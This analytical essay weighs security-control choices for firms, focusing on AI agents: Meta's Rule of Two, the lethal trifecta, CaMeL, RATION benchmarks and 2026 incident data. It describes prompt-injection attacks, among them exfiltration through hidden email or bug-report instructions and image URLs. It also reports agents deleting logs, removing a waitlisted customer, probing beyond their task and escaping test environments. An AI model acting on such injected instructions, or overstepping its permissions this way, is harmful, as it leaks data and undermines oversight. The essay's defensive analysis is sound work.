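Dennis Verslegers and Yuri Bobbert of Antwerp Management School propose to calculate returns for only some controls. In their surveys and interviews, most practitioners said they did not calculate a return on security investment. The usual reasons were a lack of data, skills or time, and a workplace culture that did not make decisions that way. About 75% nevertheless thought that quantifying cyber risk was feasible. The proposal, by Verslegers and Bobbert, in *From Gut Feel to Gains*, divides spending into three layers:

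| Layer | Examples | How to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hygiene | Patching, a second sign-in factor, an inventory of equipment | Don't justify the control; find the most efficient way to provide it |
| Compliance | Measures required by law, regulators or contracts | Compare total cost with fines, lost licences and access to markets |
| Risk-driven | Defences against threats specific to the firm or its sector | Estimate the reduction in annual loss, using ranges |

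They build on a paper from AFCEA, an association for communications and electronics professionals, which also separates simple, cheap measures from defences against sophisticated attacks. The paper attributes the lack of accepted investment principles partly to missing data on the number and impact of attacks.

The division mostly agrees with the value-of-information calculation. Basic measures tend to be cheap and effective, so analysis would rarely lead a firm to reject them. When the law requires a firm to act, it usually doesn't need analysis to decide whether to do so. The remaining choices are more likely to be close and therefore worth some analysis.

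But a control's layer is only a rough guide to whether a risk number would change the choice. A second sign-in factor is basic hygiene, yet the firm still has to choose between an app and hardware keys. Suppose the app costs $10,000 a year and prevents 60% of account takeovers, while the keys cost $60,000 and prevent 80%. Choosing the keys over the app then costs an extra $50,000 a year and saves only about $30,000 in losses. The keys are better than nothing but worse than the app, and they become the better choice only above about 0.42 takeovers a year. Verslegers and Bobbert recommend comparing basic measures by total cost of ownership, technical requirements and fit with the organisation. Cost alone would always favour the app, even at firms with enough takeovers to justify the keys.

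Verslegers and Bobbert also suggest using Gordon and Loeb's limit to catch overspending, by questioning anything that costs more than about 37% of the expected loss. The keys would fail this check even though they are better than no second factor, so the comparison with the app is a much better reason to hesitate about buying them.

Following the layers in order could cause a larger mistake. Verslegers and Bobbert argue that spending on specific scenarios brings unusually high returns only after a firm has dealt with security hygiene and compliance. They cite their school's case work but give no figures. This may be true of a typical firm, because common weaknesses cause many break-ins. But the payroll company has a serious weakness in an interface that its customers use. If it worked through every basic and legal requirement first, thieves could keep downloading pay records while staff completed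 controls that prevented much smaller losses.

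## Design rules for AI agents

When a firm is deciding about sign-in keys, it can look at how often similar firms suffer account takeovers. It has much less experience to draw on, its own or others', when it has just given an AI agent access to its email. But it knows what the agent reads, what it can reach and what it can do, and it can use several published rules to choose controls from these facts alone.

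Like baselines, the rules include a judgement about likelihood. They are based on the assumption that prompt injection will eventually succeed if attackers can put text in front of an agent, so the design has to limit what a successful injection can do. *New prompt injection papers* (Simon Willison, 2025) describes good evidence for this assumption. In one study, 14 researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (tricking a model directly into misbehaving). They adapted their attacks to each defence over many attempts and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. In a separate competition with $20,000 in prizes, 500 people defeated all 12.

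### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that an agent can have during a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that works unsupervised should have no more than two of the three. If a task needs all three in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them. Meta presents the rule as temporary, for use until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

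Meta's main example is an agent that manages someone's inbox. A spam email could contain instructions for the agent to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. This attack requires all three properties, so the developer can stop it by removing any one of them. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real mail, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft.

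A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's personal details would have to ask before booking or paying. It also could not visit web addresses it had written itself, presumably because an attacker could make it include private details in one. A research assistant that fills in forms across the web would use a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems would read only material from approved authors.

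The rule applies to a session because a model can be influenced by anything in its context window, the text it is currently processing, and a new session starts with an empty window. Meta also allows an agent to swap one property for another partway through a session. The agent might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A hidden instruction from a web page would still be in the window, but the agent could not send private data out.

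### The lethal trifecta

Meta based its rule partly on an earlier warning by Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. The agent can send the data by email, but also in the address of an image it loads from the web or a link it shows the user to click.

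According to Willison, software companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route attackers use to send data out. They cannot do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, because no supplier controls the combination. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of success.

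The trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers damage. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and can edit the customer database. If it cannot send anything outside the firm, it does not have the trifecta, but an instruction hidden in an email could still make it delete the database. Under Meta's rule, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

Willison welcomed this extension, then noticed that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as "safe". Posting on a discussion forum as simonw (2025), he pointed out that this pair can do harm even without access to anything private, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta's text is more cautious than the diagram was. It says the rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, and that an agent that follows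 it can still fail.

### An agent that fixes bugs

Suppose a software company publishes the code of its phone app but keeps its server code private. Anyone can file a bug report on its website. An agent reads the reports, looks through both sets of code, writes fixes for the app and pushes them to the public code, from which the company builds the next release.

This agent has all three properties. An attacker could file a bug report with an instruction to copy passwords from the server code into a public "fix". Willison describes a real flaw of this kind in a tool that connects agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The tool could read public bug reports and private code, and publish proposed changes.

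The company can comply with the Rule of Two in four ways:

| Change to the design | What the agent can still do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports only from staff | Investigate, fix and push without supervision | Public reports wait until an employee has investigated and rewritten them |
| Remove access to private code and the release system | Read every report and test fixes on a copy of the app | The agent can't trace bugs into the server code, and someone else has to release its fixes |
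| Remove the ability to push or communicate outside | Read every report, find the cause and leave a note for developers | Developers make every change themselves, and the agent can't look anything up online |
| Keep all three, with human approval | Everything up to the final step | Developers spend time on reviews, and fixes wait for them |

Each option has a loophole. An employee who copies a public report into a new one instead of rewriting it may copy the hidden instruction too. Approval has to cover every way the agent can send data out, including web requests, because an agent that needs permission only to push could leak the passwords by loading an image.

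How well removing access to private data protects the company depends on what counts as sensitive. If the company takes away the agent's access to the server code but still lets it push to the app, an attacker can no longer steal passwords but could still have the agent add a security hole that every customer then installs. Willison objected to this combination. The company can avoid this by treating the release system as sensitive, as the table does, but the rule doesn't require it.

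The rule therefore requires the company to give something up, but Meta leaves the choice to developers, who can compare how inconvenient each design would be. If the agent writes 30 fixes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, approval takes seven and a half hours, or about one developer's working day. That may be worthwhile if each fix would have taken two hours to write. If most bug reports come from staff anyway, ignoring the public ones is less inconvenient. The company can make this choice from its own records, without estimating how often anyone will attack.

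### Privilege separation

Another approach is to divide the agent so that the part that reads untrusted content cannot decide what to do. In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged language model plans and chooses actions while a quarantined model processes untrusted text. Google DeepMind published a more elaborate version, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, considered it a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

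*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to email the delivery date in a supplier's quote to the warehouse:

1. The privileged model sees the manager's request but not the quote. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: open the quote, find the delivery date, email it to the warehouse.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
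3. When the program needs the date, the quarantined model reads the quote and returns it.
4. The interpreter stores the date with labels for where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it checks the labels against the firm's policies.

If the quote contains a hidden instruction to email the prices to a stranger, the email is not sent, because the program has no step for it and the quarantined model cannot add one. The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong date. The warehouse would then expect the goods on the wrong day, which is much less serious than leaking the prices.

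The labels protect against an attack that separation alone would not stop. If the manager asks the agent to send the firm's price limits to the contact named in the quote, an attacker can change the contact's address. The program then runs as planned but sends the limits to the wrong person. CaMeL can stop this with a policy against sending confidential figures to an address taken from an outside document.

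This protection makes the agent less useful, though reports differ on how much. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks, and reports that CaMeL was much more secure there than several simpler defences. It predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *ToolFence* (2026) adapted CaMeL for its own AgentDojo tests and found it significantly slower than defences that filter text or add warnings to the prompt, partly because it has to write longer programs. *ToolFence* proposes a rival defence, but its finding is plausible because extra steps usually take extra time.

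The average loss can be modest even when the loss on some tasks is large. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), CaMeL and similar designs do not let the quarantined model return any context to the privileged one. This hardly matters for the delivery date task, since the manager's request is enough to plan the work. It matters more for the bug-fixing agent, whose next step depends on the contents of the bug report. A developer could let a few narrow values through, such as a line number or a choice from a fixed list of app features. An attacker would struggle to hide an instruction in such values, but they also make an unfamiliar bug hard to describe.

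*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a simpler design, built on the open-source agent OpenClaw. The design separates the agents' access to tools and makes them exchange messages in a fixed format. The test used 649 attacks, chosen because they had all worked against a single agent. With the fixed format alone, 14% still succeeded. With separate agents alone, only two attacks (0.31%) did, and with both measures none did. These results support the idea that structure matters more than cleaning up the text. But an attacker who knew about the new design would write different attacks, and most of the 12 defences that later failed also had excellent reported results.

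### Least privilege and human approval

Under least privilege, an agent has only the access its task requires, and only while the task lasts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes an agent with too much access. In this scenario, a firm lets a software-updating agent write to any file on its computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If it could write only to the programs it updates, it could not delete the logs, however persuasive the request.

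OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it has permission to take. The agencies want firms to check permission for each request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the system granted at start-up and never rechecked.

Least privilege removes only the access that a task doesn't need. The bug-fixing agent needs all three of Meta's properties, so least privilege would narrow them without removing any. The agent might see one product's code instead of the whole company's, and lose its access when each fix is finished. The Rule of Two would still require the company to remove one property or have someone approve the fixes.

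Approval is the most flexible of these controls because the agent keeps all its abilities. The agencies recommend it for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting important records. They add that the system's designers or operators should decide when the agent needs approval, since an agent that made this decision itself could choose not to ask.

The weakness of approval is that people click through requests without reading them. Meta gives the example of a user "blindly confirming" a warning. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a working day and one request a month is malicious, the reviewer sees about 4,200 requests for each malicious one, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. Confident, polished explanations from agents have also misled people into approving harmful actions, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz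 and Del Rosario, 2025).

A firm can reduce this problem by asking for approval less often and showing the reviewer better information. It might let the agent email colleagues without approval and require approval only for new outside addresses. The request could show the recipient and attachments recorded by the mail system instead of the agent's description of them. For the bug-fixing agent, the reviewer should see the changed lines of code and a warning if any of them contains something that looks like a password.

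Frequent approval requests also annoy people enough that they stop using the control. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison notes that Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which the agent requests permission much less often, the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several plans. This may be reasonable if Anthropic's other safeguards are good enough, but a firm that chose human approval as its control would need to check that the setting still requires it.

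### Official and sector guidance

The agencies' joint guidance is the closest thing to an official rule for agents. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some of its advice is direct enough to decide cases, such as that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and require human approval before any high-impact action. Taken literally, the limit on tasks is stricter than the Rule of Two, because the bug-fixing agent could not open private server code even if a person approved every fix.

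Most of the document, however, is an unranked list of roughly 100 recommended practices, from separate cryptographic identities for each agent to tests of whether agents can evade their monitors. It leaves each organisation to decide what "low-risk" means. To choose safeguards for particular actions, it recommends a risk assessment that classifies the actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so a firm still has to estimate likelihood to distinguish between them. The guidance is also written partly for critical infrastructure and defence, where it says agents already support mission-critical work, so much of its advice on high-stakes actions is for uses that its opening pages advise against.

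In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, released its 2026 list of the ten most critical risks for applications that use agents (OWASP, 2025). The entries include goal hijacking through hidden prompts, misuse of legitimate tools, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos and colleagues match most of the entries to a real incident. OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The list helps answer the threat-modelling question "What can go wrong?" and includes suggested mitigations, but a firm cannot use it to decide whether its bug-fixing agent may push code.

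NIST plans to adapt its control catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and modify controls for a particular technology. An overlay for agents could settle many of a firm's choices of controls, because it would provide a starting set, as the baselines do. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. So far, the project has published only an annotated outline for a different use, predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. That outline, from NIST (2026), assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. The project's change of name in October 2026 added no controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that the name changed because an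 executive order had told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. For each way that a system of interacting agents can fail, they offer measures that prevent the failure, limit the damage, check that the other measures work, or provide the identities and records that the rest rely on. They explicitly decline to prescribe controls, and leave each organisation that uses such a system to choose according to its exposure, the cost and the intended use.

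Reid and colleagues sort systems by design, according to who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several may share a platform with agreed rules, or the agents may interact with strangers' agents on the open internet. A firm can tell from this which controls are available to it. It can turn off its own faulty agent, but it can only ask a platform to remove somebody else's, and on the open internet there may be nobody to ask.

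Reid and colleagues also asked companies how they were using agents in mid-2026. Most used them either internally, where staff or software could check the output, or for narrow customer-facing tasks with strict limits. They had not yet seen any company deliberately connect agents from different parts of the business. These companies were only a selection, but their caution looks more like the Rule of Two than a calculation of expected loss.

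### What yes-or-no rules miss

The Rule of Two applies regardless of how much harm an agent could do. Suppose a canteen's agent reads menus from outside caterers, sees staff lunch orders and emails the caterers. A payroll company's agent reads customers' emails, sees pay records and sends replies. Both agents have all three properties, so both need supervision under the rule, although the first could leak lunch orders and the second could expose thousands of people to fraud. If approval costs each firm $20,000 a year in staff time, the canteen is almost certainly spending more than the protection is worth.

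The canteen could reply that lunch orders are not sensitive data, so its agent has only two of the properties. That is sensible, but the firm is using a judgement about impact to decide whether the rule applies. A severity scale would make that judgement explicit. A firm might let an agent act alone if the worst result is trivial and reversible, require approval if it is serious, and forbid the combination if it is ruinous. Such a scale needs no estimate of likelihood. Reid and colleagues also argue that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor, which requires some idea of how often failures happen.

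Agents that each follow the rule can also break it together. A help-desk agent might turn emails from the public into tickets, with no access to private data. A coding agent might read those tickets, open private code and push changes, assuming that the tickets come from colleagues. Neither agent has all three properties, but an instruction in a stranger's email can end up in a ticket and reach the agent with access to private code. The firm can prevent this by treating a ticket as untrusted whenever any of its text came from outside, which requires someone to trace the text to its source. The joint guidance also warns that an agent can be compromised through another agent it fully trusts.

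Harm can also build up through repeated actions. If a customer-service agent may refund up to $50 without approval, an attacker who gets it to issue 2,000 refunds of $50 overnight takes $100,000 without exceeding that limit. Requiring approval for larger refunds would not prevent this loss, but a daily limit on total refunds would reduce it.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system in August 2026 to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not undo. Meta says that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes, and the assistant was pursuing what its user had asked for. Requiring approval before any irreversible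 change might have stopped it, but the user who wanted the class would have given that approval, and the customer who lost a place on the waiting list would have had no say.

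## Risk numbers for AI agents

The Rule of Two treats the canteen's agent and the payroll company's agent alike, but a loss estimate should differ between them. The FAIR Institute has published a loss estimate for an agent that emails suppliers. Researchers at Perplexity, an AI search company, and Purdue University have instead written software that sets numerical limits on what an agent may do during a task, which they describe as limits on risk.

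### An agent that emails vendors

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* analyzes the example of an agent that checks the security of a firm's vendors. The agent scans 500 vendors a day for weaknesses visible from the internet, compares the results with internal records and emails vendors to ask for fixes. The danger is that it sends an important partner, such as a cloud provider, an email that reads like a legal threat or blackmail.

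The article assumes that 0.5% of scans go wrong, because the model makes something up or because of a prompt injection. It puts the direct cost of a bad email at $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. From these figures it derives 2.5 bad emails a week and an ALE of $6 million to $12 million.

However, 0.5% of 500 is 2.5, and the agent scans 500 vendors every day. The article's assumptions therefore give 2.5 bad emails a day:

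| | 2.5 a week, as published | 2.5 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad emails a year | 130 | 913 |
| Annual loss at $50,000 each | $6.5 million | $46 million |
| Annual loss at $250,000 each | $32.5 million | $228 million |

Even the weekly rate doesn't produce the published range. An ALE of $12 million from 130 emails works out to about $92,000 per email, far below the article's upper figure. The total also apparently leaves out the millions of dollars in secondary losses that the article mentions, such as disrupted supply chains.

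The corrected figures are hard to believe, because a firm whose agent sent two or three defamatory emails a day would turn it off within a week. Most faulty emails would only confuse the vendor, so the share of scans that lead to a legal settlement must be far below 0.5%. Correct arithmetic would have shown that 0.5% was too high, but confusing days with weeks made the result look more reasonable.

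The error did not affect the recommendation. In the second of five steps, the FAIR Institute applies the Rule of Two and concludes that the agent cannot run unsupervised, because it reads untrusted web content, sees internal records and sends email. It estimates losses in the third step. The main control, which appears in the fourth, is a person who reads each draft and clicks "send". The firm could have chosen that control before anyone estimated a loss.

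Even without the Rule of Two, the estimate would not have needed to be accurate. The controls cost $80,000. If they stopped every bad email, and each would have cost $50,000, they would pay for themselves at 1.6 bad emails a year, or one in every 114,000 scans. The article assumed one in 200, so the controls would still be worth buying if its failure rate were 500 times too high.

Numbers would have been more useful for deciding which controls to add to human approval, but the article doesn't analyse that choice. It recommends adding a filter on incoming web text, a second model to check drafts for threatening language, and a fresh session for sending emails, which is never given the raw web text. According to the article, approval alone brings the agent's vulnerability to blackmail scenarios "near zero". If so, the other controls can prevent almost nothing more, and the firm should ask what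 each adds, as the National Bureau of Standards advised in 1979.

The extra controls are worth more if the reviewer makes mistakes. According to the article, the annual loss would fall below $50,000. At $50,000 an email, that is less than one bad email a year, so the reviewer would have to catch at least 99.9% of the 913 bad drafts a year. If the agent drafted an email to every vendor it scanned and the reviewer spent a minute on each, the review would take more than eight hours a day. The $80,000 is the cost "to implement" the controls and may not include that time.

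The estimate might still help get a budget approved, because directors can understand it even if they have never heard of prompt injection. The case study ends with a pitch to the board, in which $80,000 of controls cuts a $12 million loss to under $50,000, a return of nearly 150 times the cost.

A loss estimate can also help a firm decide whether to use an agent at all, which the Rule of Two doesn't address. In another of the FAIR Institute's examples, an agent brings $2 million in productivity, and its expected annual loss is $5 million without controls and under $100,000 with them. On those figures, the agent is worth running only with the controls. Confusing days with weeks could make the $5 million estimate seven times too high, in which case the agent would be worth running even without controls.

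### How RATION limits an agent

Access control determines which people and programs may read or change something. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a risk-based version, in which access decisions would take account of how much risk is acceptable. Few organisations adopted it. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, argue that it suits AI agents better than it suited people. Employees often have broad permissions, but they work slowly and have reason to fear punishment. An agent works at machine speed, and punishment does not deter it. In one of their examples, an instruction hidden in a log gets an agent to restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but the repeated restarts keep the service offline.

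The RATION system sets limits for each task before the agent starts. A language model reads the user's request and turns anything the user specified into an explicit limit, such as a single permitted recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. It also assigns the task to a category, such as payments or scheduling.

Each category has further limits based on records of earlier, harmless runs. The agent may use only the tools that were used in those runs. RATION also counts the agent's tool calls, write actions (those that change data or contact an outside party) and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The threshold for each count is the 95th percentile of the earlier runs. For example, if 95 out of 100 runs had no more than four write actions, the threshold is four.

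Ordinary software then checks every action before it happens. If an action breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list, the software blocks it and reports the broken rule to the agent. If an action would take a count over its threshold, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and consider whether the action is necessary. The agent may then propose it again. The threshold rises by half after each interruption, so the agent doesn't have to stop at every step.

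The thresholds therefore slow an agent down without stopping it. With a starting threshold of four write actions, the agent has to pause before its 5th, 7th, 10th and 14th. If an attacker instructed it to issue 2,000 refunds of $50, it would pause only 16 times on this schedule, and it could continue after each pause if it still treated the instruction as legitimate. An explicit limit on total refunds would stop the agent. Du and colleagues designed the pauses for tests in which the agent works alone, and suggest that a system with a user present could ask the user instead.

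### What the tests found

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, which are sets of simulated tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. The hardest, DTap, covers 14 domains, including finance, medicine and customer service, and an automated attacker wrote its attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached. Each cell gives the result without RATION and then with it:

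| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

On each benchmark, none of the 13 other defences compared had both a lower attack success rate than RATION and a higher share of tasks completed under attack. One defence, which fixes the agent's tools in advance, cut attack success on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks.

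The comparison also adds to the conflicting reports about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but cut the share of tasks completed with no attack from 86.0% to 42.5%. On AgentDyn, where the agent often has to plan its next step from what it has just read, the agent completed no tasks with CaMeL. An older model, GPT-4.1, did the planning in both tests, and a newer one might do better. Du and colleagues were also testing their own system, RATION, against defences they had set up themselves, which may have favoured it.

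The average attack success rate with RATION, 16.5%, hides large differences between kinds of work. On DTap's customer service tasks, RATION cut attack success from 40.6% to 4.0%, but attacks still succeeded 35.3% of the time on coding tasks and 39.4% on medical tasks. A firm with a coding agent would underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

Most of the protection came from the explicit limits. Du and colleagues added RATION's parts one at a time, using DTap's telecoms tasks and AgentDyn:

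| Parts in use | Attack success, DTap telecoms | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Explicit limits and tool list | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Explicit limits, tool list and thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The thresholds did not change the attack success rate on the telecoms tasks. On AgentDyn they lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. Raising the thresholds from the 80th percentile to the highest recorded count changed the attack success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

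Thresholds may be more useful when the agent itself goes beyond its task. In 12 tasks, the web page the user had asked for was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in ten of them, typically probing parts of the site it hadn't been asked to visit. With RATION, it did so in none. Du and colleagues credit the cumulative counts, but they didn't test the thresholds separately here, so the other limits may have helped.

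### Whether a count of actions is a risk

Du and colleagues use the term "implicit risks" for unusually high action counts, which don't measure how likely an attack is or how much loss it would cause. For example, RATION counts 20 write actions when an agent adds 20 lunches to a calendar, but only one when it sends an email that leaks every pay record.

The 95th percentile gives only the probability that a harmless run will stay within the threshold. The probability that a run above the threshold is under attack could be very different. Suppose attackers target one run in 1,000, and half of the attacked runs exceed the threshold, along with 5% of the harmless ones. Then only about 1% of the runs above the threshold are under attack. At those odds, it makes sense to ask the agent to reconsider instead of shutting it down.

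RATION is therefore closer to a set of decision rules. It needs the user's request and the records of earlier runs, which a firm can have without forecasting anything. Some of its explicit limits cap the possible loss without estimating how likely a loss is. For example, an agent that may make three transfers of at most $200 each cannot transfer more than $600, even if someone deceives it.

A firm could move closer to JASON's idea by giving each action a cost in dollars and each task a budget. Du and colleagues allow for this, since they expect firms to add measures suited to their own fields. They keep the existing counts separate. Combining them into a single score would require somebody to decide how many tokens are as bad as one email.

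The label matters most when someone reports the results. RATION cut attack success on DTap by 57%, but a board might hear that it cut risk by 57%. That would be true only if attacks stayed equally frequent, the test attacks resembled real ones, and the attacks RATION stopped would have caused the same average loss as those it missed.

### What an attack success rate adds to a loss estimate

In FAIR's terms, an attack success rate estimates susceptibility, the share of attempts that cause a loss. A firm can therefore use tests to estimate susceptibility before and after it adds a control, whereas analysts using the original FAIR model had to supply their own estimates.

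Suppose a firm would lose $30,000 if its purchasing agent leaked confidential prices. A defence costs $20,000 a year and cuts the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. The number of attacks a year at which it pays for itself is:

20,000 / ((0.387 − 0.165) × 30,000) ≈ 3

The firm should buy the defence if it expects more than about three planted files a year. But the attack success rate doesn't help it judge whether to expect one file or 1,000, because every run used to calculate the rate contained an attack. The firm also can't get the $30,000 from the test, which counts a leaked lunch order and a leaked payroll as equal successes.

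The success rate also depends on how many times the attacker tries. If each attempt against the defended agent had an independent 16.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have an 84% chance of at least one success, compared with 99% against the undefended agent. A defence that stops 57% of successful single attempts would then stop about 16% of successful ten-attempt campaigns. The real chance after ten attempts is probably lower than 84%, because some tasks resist every attempt and others are compromised on the first, but an estimate based on single attempts can still make a defence look much more effective than it is.

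Defences also generally do worse against attackers who know them and adapt than against a fixed set of attacks, as happened to the 12 defences that Willison described. Du and colleagues found that adaptive attacks generally raised success rates against both RATION and rival defences. An analyst who expects determined attackers should therefore treat the attack success rate from a fixed test as a minimum.

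Finally, the rate belongs to a particular model and goes out of date when the firm replaces it. Du and colleagues ran two OpenAI models without any defence:

| Tasks | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| DTap travel | 50.8% | 53.3% |

The main tests on AgentDyn and AgentDojo used GPT-4.1 because the newer GPT-5.4 left almost no successful attacks to prevent. On AgentDyn, switching to GPT-5.4 would protect a firm better than adding RATION to GPT-4.1, with attack success rates of 0.0% and 1.4% respectively. Yet GPT-5.4 was no safer than GPT-4.1 on ASB or on DTap's travel tasks, so its near-zero scores may only mean that it resists particular kinds of attack. Success rates also varied widely among undefended models of a similar age, from 23.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on DTap's telecoms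 tasks.

Some researchers use expert judgement to turn test scores into probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which concerns harm that AI causes or helps people to cause, multiplies how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the chance that the whole sequence succeeds and by the resulting harm. It links these factors to measurable indicators. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts did this by assuming that a model had reached a particular benchmark score when they made their estimates. Analysts could do the same for attacks on agents. Their estimates about attackers would still be guesses, but they would be on record for others to question.

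### Loss data on agents

A loss estimate for an agent still requires knowing how often attacks occur and how much a successful one costs. Several surveys and insurance reports from 2026 are relevant, but none provides both figures.

*AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 501 US IT and security leaders. Of these, 77% said that an AI agent at their company had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% had a confirmed case. The definition of an incident is broad, data on losses are missing, and IRONSCALES, which commissioned the survey, sells email security.

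Hinton (2026), in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents*, reports a lower figure from a larger survey sponsored by the security company RSA, in which 40.7% of 2,551 leaders said an agent had led to a security incident at their organisation. The two surveys covered different countries and company sizes, but their different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because an agent can act on misleading content without causing what a firm would call a security incident.

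We can roughly estimate how often cases occur from the share of companies with at least one confirmed case. If every company had the same rate and cases were independent, a 57% share would mean about 0.84 cases per company per year. If rates differ between companies, the average must be higher. At 0.84 cases a year, a company would spend $420 a year on clean-up if a typical case costs $500, and $840,000 if it costs $1 million. We therefore can't tell from the surveys whether a $20,000 defence is worthwhile.

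Such answers from the RSA survey are also hard to interpret. Among leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA's report suggests that companies may have invested after an incident and become more confident as a result, or that leaders may be more confident than their controls justify. Companies with better monitoring may also notice more incidents, in which case a company would appear less safe after improving its monitoring.

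Insurers see costs as well as incidents, but they rarely know which costs came from agents. Allianz Commercial says in a press release (LiveNews.co.nz, *Allianz*, 2026) that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in commercial insurers' current claims data, although businesses rank it as their second-biggest risk. The insurer thinks the confirmed claims understate the losses. Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026) reports that insurers record many of these losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI's part in them. The larger claims Allianz describes involve driver-assistance systems and misleading statements to shareholders, so they are of little help in estimating what a purchasing agent might leak.

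Other records have the same limitation. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear. In the best-known agent incidents of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, but no damage was reported, according to Rooprai and Saini (2026) in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*. Insurers were still working out whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker under their existing policies.

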